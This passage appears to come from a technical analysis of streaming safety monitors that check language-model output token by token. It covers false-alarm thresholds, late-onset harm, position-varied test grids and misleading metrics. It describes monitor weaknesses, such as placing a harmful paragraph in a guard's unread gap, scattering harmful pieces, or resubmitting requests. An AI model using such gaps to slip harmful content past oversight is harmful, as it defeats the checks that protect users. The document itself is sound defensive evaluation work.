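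Keeping the rate at 1% for 10,000-token responses requires a *q* of about 1 in a million. In theory, this makes detection only slightly worse. In the earlier example with normally distributed noise, harmful tokens score 4 standard deviations above harmless ones. The threshold would have to rise from about 4.3 to 4.8 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the share of ten-token harmful phrases that trigger an alarm would fall from 99% to 92%.

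Real guards lose much more. Zibakhsh and colleagues set thresholds so that three monitors flagged at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of 1,703 harmless responses. One monitor was their own ToRA, a small add-on that shares the protected model's weights and runs a safety check inside it.

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught at 5% | At 1% | Median delay in tokens, at 5% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B | 84.7% | 61.0% | 7 and 17 |
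| ToRA | 83.6% | 59.5% | 5 and 8 |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 48.5% | 7 and 12 |

All three lost more than 23 points. Most of these responses turn harmful in their first sentence, so the table provides little evidence about late harm. It does show that a detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. The limit for Anthropic's production system, 0.05% of real traffic, is far stricter than 1%.

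Because neighbouring tokens tend to be wrong together, an operator shouldn't calculate the rate per response from the rate per token. It is better to measure it directly, by recording the highest score in each of many harmless responses and setting the threshold so that only a share α of those maxima exceed it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, do this with a method called conformal risk control. If a threshold wrongly flags a share *R* of *m* harmless responses, they accept it only when:

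(*m* · *R* + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ α

For α = 0.1%, setting a threshold that can raise an alarm requires at least 999 harmless responses, even if none of them triggers it. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible samples. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* reports that 3.5% of new harmless videos crossed a threshold that was based on 112 harmless videos and had a target of 1%.

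Holding the false-alarm rate constant across text lengths can also change what a result means. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B missed far more harmful texts as they got longer. But it also flagged fewer harmless ones (21.5% at 256 words and 4.8% at 32,768), so its scores had apparently shifted towards "safe" for all texts. A lower flagging threshold for long texts would recover some of the lost recall. The published figures don't show how much, but they probably overstate how much worse the guard became at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

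### Six requirements

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Score every token | Harm in a stretch that the guard never reads |
| Train on late onsets with harmless twins | Judging the question or the opening instead of the answer |
| Score short passages locally | Harmless text outweighing a harmful passage |
| Have a separate judge read everything so far | Harm in scattered pieces, and evidence lost between them |
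| Include the user's question | Text that looks innocent on its own |
| Latch alarms | Later harmless text cancelling an alarm |

A guard that leaves even one stretch unread fails the condition, because the limits apply to the onset position where it performs worst. HaloGuard 2.0's two windows would skip about 930 of the roast guide's 4,000 tokens. If the guard caught everything it read, its recall averaged over all positions would be 77%, but an attacker who put the forbidden paragraph in the gap would succeed every time. A cascade has the same problem wherever its low-compute first stage fails to call the stronger guard.

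Training on late onsets depends on good labels, and an automatic labeler can fail on the hardest examples. Zibakhsh and colleagues used Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B to find the onset in each harmful training response, and it found one in 88.4% of them. In the rest, they labeled the sampled positions harmless and only the final token harmful. A response with subtle harm could easily be labeled this way, which would train the monitor not to flag the harm until the final token.

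Each harmful training response should be paired with a harmless one that has the same question and opening. Otherwise a guard can learn that a long introduction predicts harm. *SingProbe Technical Report* includes harmless responses of this kind in its test set, made by having a model safely continue the harmless beginning of a response that later turned harmful.

For local scoring, a passage's score should stay the same when more harmless text comes before it. A guard that processes only a short window has this property by design, while one that attends to the whole response has to be trained to have it.

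Local scoring can't detect five sentences that are harmful only in combination. Detecting them requires a judge that rereads the response from the beginning, but it doesn't have to do so at every token. Rereading the roast guide every 400 tokens would mean processing 22,000 tokens, compared with about 8 million for rereading it at every token. A language model made the onset labels for the dataset in *SingProbe Technical Report* in much the same way, by reading the response up to the end of each sentence and stopping at the first prefix it considered unsafe.

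Both monitors need the user's question as input. Lenin and colleagues point out that whether a sentence offering "the recipe" is harmful depends entirely on what the user asked for.

### Where the requirements conflict

Latching makes every false alarm final, which calls for a high threshold, but catching a short passage late in a response requires a low one. The video study eases this conflict with a cascade. When a lightweight probe could stop a video by itself, viewers saw 6.61 harmful frames on average and the system interrupted 4.4% of harmless videos. When the probe only called a slower video model, which made the decision, those figures fell to 2.35 frames and 0.4%. A false alarm from the probe then uses some extra computing time instead of cutting off the user's answer, so the probe's threshold can be much lower. A text monitor could work the same way, latching only on the slower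 model's decision. The combined system can't, however, catch anything the slower model would miss.

A monitor that reads only a short window of text can miss harm that depends on distant context. The separate judge can catch what the monitor misses, but it reads the long text in which harmful passages get diluted. One possible compromise is for the local monitor to pass every mildly suspicious sentence to the judge, which would read only those sentences and the question. This would shorten 3,000 words to a few hundred, but it would fail when no sentence looks suspicious on its own. No one appears to have tested this approach on streamed responses.

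False alarms from two monitors also add up. If the operator allows false alarms on 0.1% of responses, it can limit each monitor to 0.05%, which keeps the total within 0.1%. Each monitor then needs a higher threshold, so it misses more harmful content.

A guard that sees the question relies on the prompt shortcut again unless its training includes enough matched pairs. Even then, the version of HaloGuard that best caught late harm scored lower on ordinary benchmarks, so an operator who selects a guard by benchmark score will tend to pick one that is worse at catching late harm.

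A streaming guard doesn't know how long a response will be, so a constant threshold has to suit the longest one allowed, which makes it higher than necessary for short ones. A threshold that rises as the response grows avoids this but makes late harm harder to catch. Schirmer and colleagues use a constant threshold and list as a limitation that scores may depend on position. They suggest setting a separate threshold for each step. This would help if scores for harmless text drift downwards in long responses, as they seem to with Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, because the threshold could fall with them.

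### A test for the condition

The test starts with harmful passages that the guard catches when they come first in a short response. This gives a reference point, so any later miss must come from the placement. The tester then varies the placement over a grid like this one:

| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| Harmless tokens before the passage | 0, 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 |
| Harmless tokens after it | 0, 1,000, 4,000 |
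| Spread | One block, five pieces close together, five pieces far apart |

The grid has 45 combinations. If a guard catches all of 59 independent examples in one combination, the tester can be 95% confident that the guard's miss rate there is below 5%. Testing the whole grid this way would take 2,655 responses, a modest number for a company that runs a chat service. With 45 combinations, one or two may look bad by chance, so the tester should retest the worst ones with new passages.

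The scattered cases should include some passages whose pieces are harmful individually and others whose pieces are harmful only together. Missing the first kind suggests that the monitor didn't retain evidence or never scored it highly enough, while missing the second suggests that it can't connect the pieces.

The grid can't separate delay from dilution, but an operator with access to the guard's internals can do so by scoring each passage in three conditions:

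1. The passage alone.
2. The passage at its late position, with the earlier text hidden from the guard.
3. The passage at its late position, with the earlier text visible.

A drop between conditions 1 and 2 comes from the position, and a drop between 2 and 3 comes from the harmless text. Chen and colleagues hid the surrounding text in a similar way, but only to study guards that read finished texts.

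Each harmful response needs a harmless counterpart of the same length, because adding a long opening only to the harmful responses can make a guard look good based on length alone. For example, a guard might give every token a random score and judge each response by its highest one. If the harmful responses are twice as long as the harmless ones, they contain two-thirds of the tokens in any harmful-harmless pair, so the highest score falls in the harmful response two-thirds of the time. The guard would get an AUROC of 0.67 without detecting anything.

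Testing the false-alarm limit takes a larger sample than measuring the miss rate. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 harmless responses of a given length with no alarms. In the video study, one of 225 harmless videos was interrupted (0.4%), so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 2.47%.

The grid uses joined texts, so a guard may learn to detect the join instead of the harmful content. A test for this should include some harmless responses that switch just as abruptly from one harmless subject to another.

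The test also needs long responses that a model wrote from beginning to end, preferably the model that the guard will protect. Li, Wu and colleagues tested *Kelp* on answers from Qwen3-8B. Training it on answers from Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as training it on Qwen3-8B's own, but training it on answers from Llama-3.1-8B worked notably worse, especially when any single token could trigger the alarm. Models' reasoning text is another natural source of long examples. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes detection there as significantly harder because the text is informal and unstructured, and its guard caught unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

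Finally, some testers should be free to choose the placement after seeing where earlier responses were stopped. A fixed grid covers only the positions its designers thought of, and developers may end up training on it. Adaptive testers can also retry. If the detector misses 5% of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 40%. In the video study, an attacker who resubmitted the same request raised the total harmful frames shown from 2.53 to 8.28. A limit per response doesn't limit the total a persistent attacker can get, so the operator also needs a rule for repeated alarms.

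### What an average F1 hides

F1 on a benchmark mostly reflects the common cases. In the first training corpus of Lenin and colleagues, 2.2% of harmful responses have a late onset. On a test set with the same mix, if a guard with 90% precision and recall started missing every late onset, its F1 would fall only from 90 to about 89.

It can also make a useless monitor seem effective. Li, Wu and colleagues tested monitors on MMSafetyBench, a set of requests with images. Three of them had F1 scores of 0.7097, 0.7097 and 0.7096 when any token could trigger an alarm. If a share *p* of responses is harmful, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 2*p* / (1 + *p*), which is 0.7097 for *p* = 55%. The match suggests that these monitors stopped nearly every response, harmful or not. *Kelp* scored 0.80, only about 0.09 higher.

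Guards with similar F1 scores can differ much more in how many harmful responses they catch. Zibakhsh and colleagues found that SingProbe's average F1 on eight response benchmarks was 2.8 points below that of Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B. With both guards set to a 5% false-alarm rate, SingProbe caught 12.9 percentage points fewer of the 813 harmful responses. The two comparisons used different datasets, but they also used different thresholds, since each guard's F1 was measured at its own threshold.

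Timing doesn't affect F1, since an alarm on the first token counts the same as one on the first harmful token. The AUROC results in *SingProbe Technical Report* show that ignoring timing can change which guard looks best. Averaged over three datasets, the probe trained with *Kelp*'s method was the best of nine guards at separating harmful responses from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.991. But it was the worst of the five probes at separating harmful tokens from harmless ones, with 0.919.

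Benchmark labels limit the precision of all these scores. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an earlier version of their guard, they judged only two-thirds to be real mistakes. Most of the others came from wrong benchmark labels or from differences between the benchmark's policy and their own. They also found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points, an advantage that a deployed guard wouldn't have. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that one guard is better overall, and no evidence that it detects late harm better.

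### What existing tests measure

StreamGuardBench, which Li, Wu and colleagues built to test *Kelp*, has about 268,000 question-and-answer pairs. The answers are natural text of the kind a deployed guard would see, and the benchmark reports both last-token and any-token F1 scores. On prompts from WildGuard, the monitor ShieldHead scored 0.59 on last-token F1 but only 0.33 on any-token F1. The any-token rule flags everything the last-token rule does, so the lower score must come from extra false alarms.

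That comparison is useful, but StreamGuardBench labels only whole responses, so it can't show whether an alarm came at the right place. It also doesn't place the same harmful content at different positions. It measures whether a guard can avoid false alarms partway through a response more than whether it can detect harmful content that appears late.

Schirmer and colleagues come closer to what is needed on false alarms, because they count a harmless response as wrongly flagged if an alarm occurs at any step, as *SentGuard* also does. They also report power (the share of harmful responses flagged) and detection delay (the share of the response completed when a correct alarm occurs). Their monitor's power was close to 1 on FineHarm, where it used a guard trained on that dataset, but stayed below 0.8 on red-team conversations scored by Llama Guard.

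Their delay measure can make a monitor look better when it misses late harm, because the measure counts from the start of the response and includes only the responses caught. Suppose half of the harmful responses turn harmful 10% of the way through and the other half at 90%. A perfect monitor has an average delay of 50%. A monitor that misses every late case but is otherwise perfect has an average delay of 10%, and its misses show up only in its power, which is 50%.

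Schirmer and colleagues can also set the threshold to limit misses instead of false alarms. Either guarantee assumes that future responses resemble the sample used to set the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for false alarms, because harmless responses mostly come from ordinary users' requests, but not for misses, because attackers look for responses unlike those in the sample.

The video study is the closest existing model for a test of position. Its unsafe requests come in pairs that ask for the same harmful content, either immediately or after an ordinary opening scene. It reports exposure alongside the share of harmless videos interrupted. The table shows the average number of harmful frames that viewers saw with the probe and video model in place, compared with no defense:

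| Kind of harm | Harm from the start | Late harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 0.32 of 68.77 (0.5%) | 1.71 of 60.12 (2.8%) |
| Violence | 1.04 of 54.61 (1.9%) | 3.71 of 40.11 (9.2%) |
| Disturbing imagery | 4.39 of 59.13 (7.4%) | 2.34 of 39.37 (5.9%) |
| Harmful sequences of actions | 3.89 of 15.69 (24.8%) | 2.68 of 12.29 (21.8%) |

With late onset, the defense did clearly worse on pornography and violence and slightly better on the other two categories, though each group has only 36 to 56 videos. An average over all four categories would have hidden this difference.

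The frame counts also show that exposure can be a misleading measure. When harm starts late, less of the video remains, so even a complete miss exposes the viewer to fewer harmful frames. The same would happen in text if the harmful part ran to the end of the response. A test of text guards should therefore report the miss rate, along with exposure as a share of the harmful text a user would see without a guard when harm starts at the same point.
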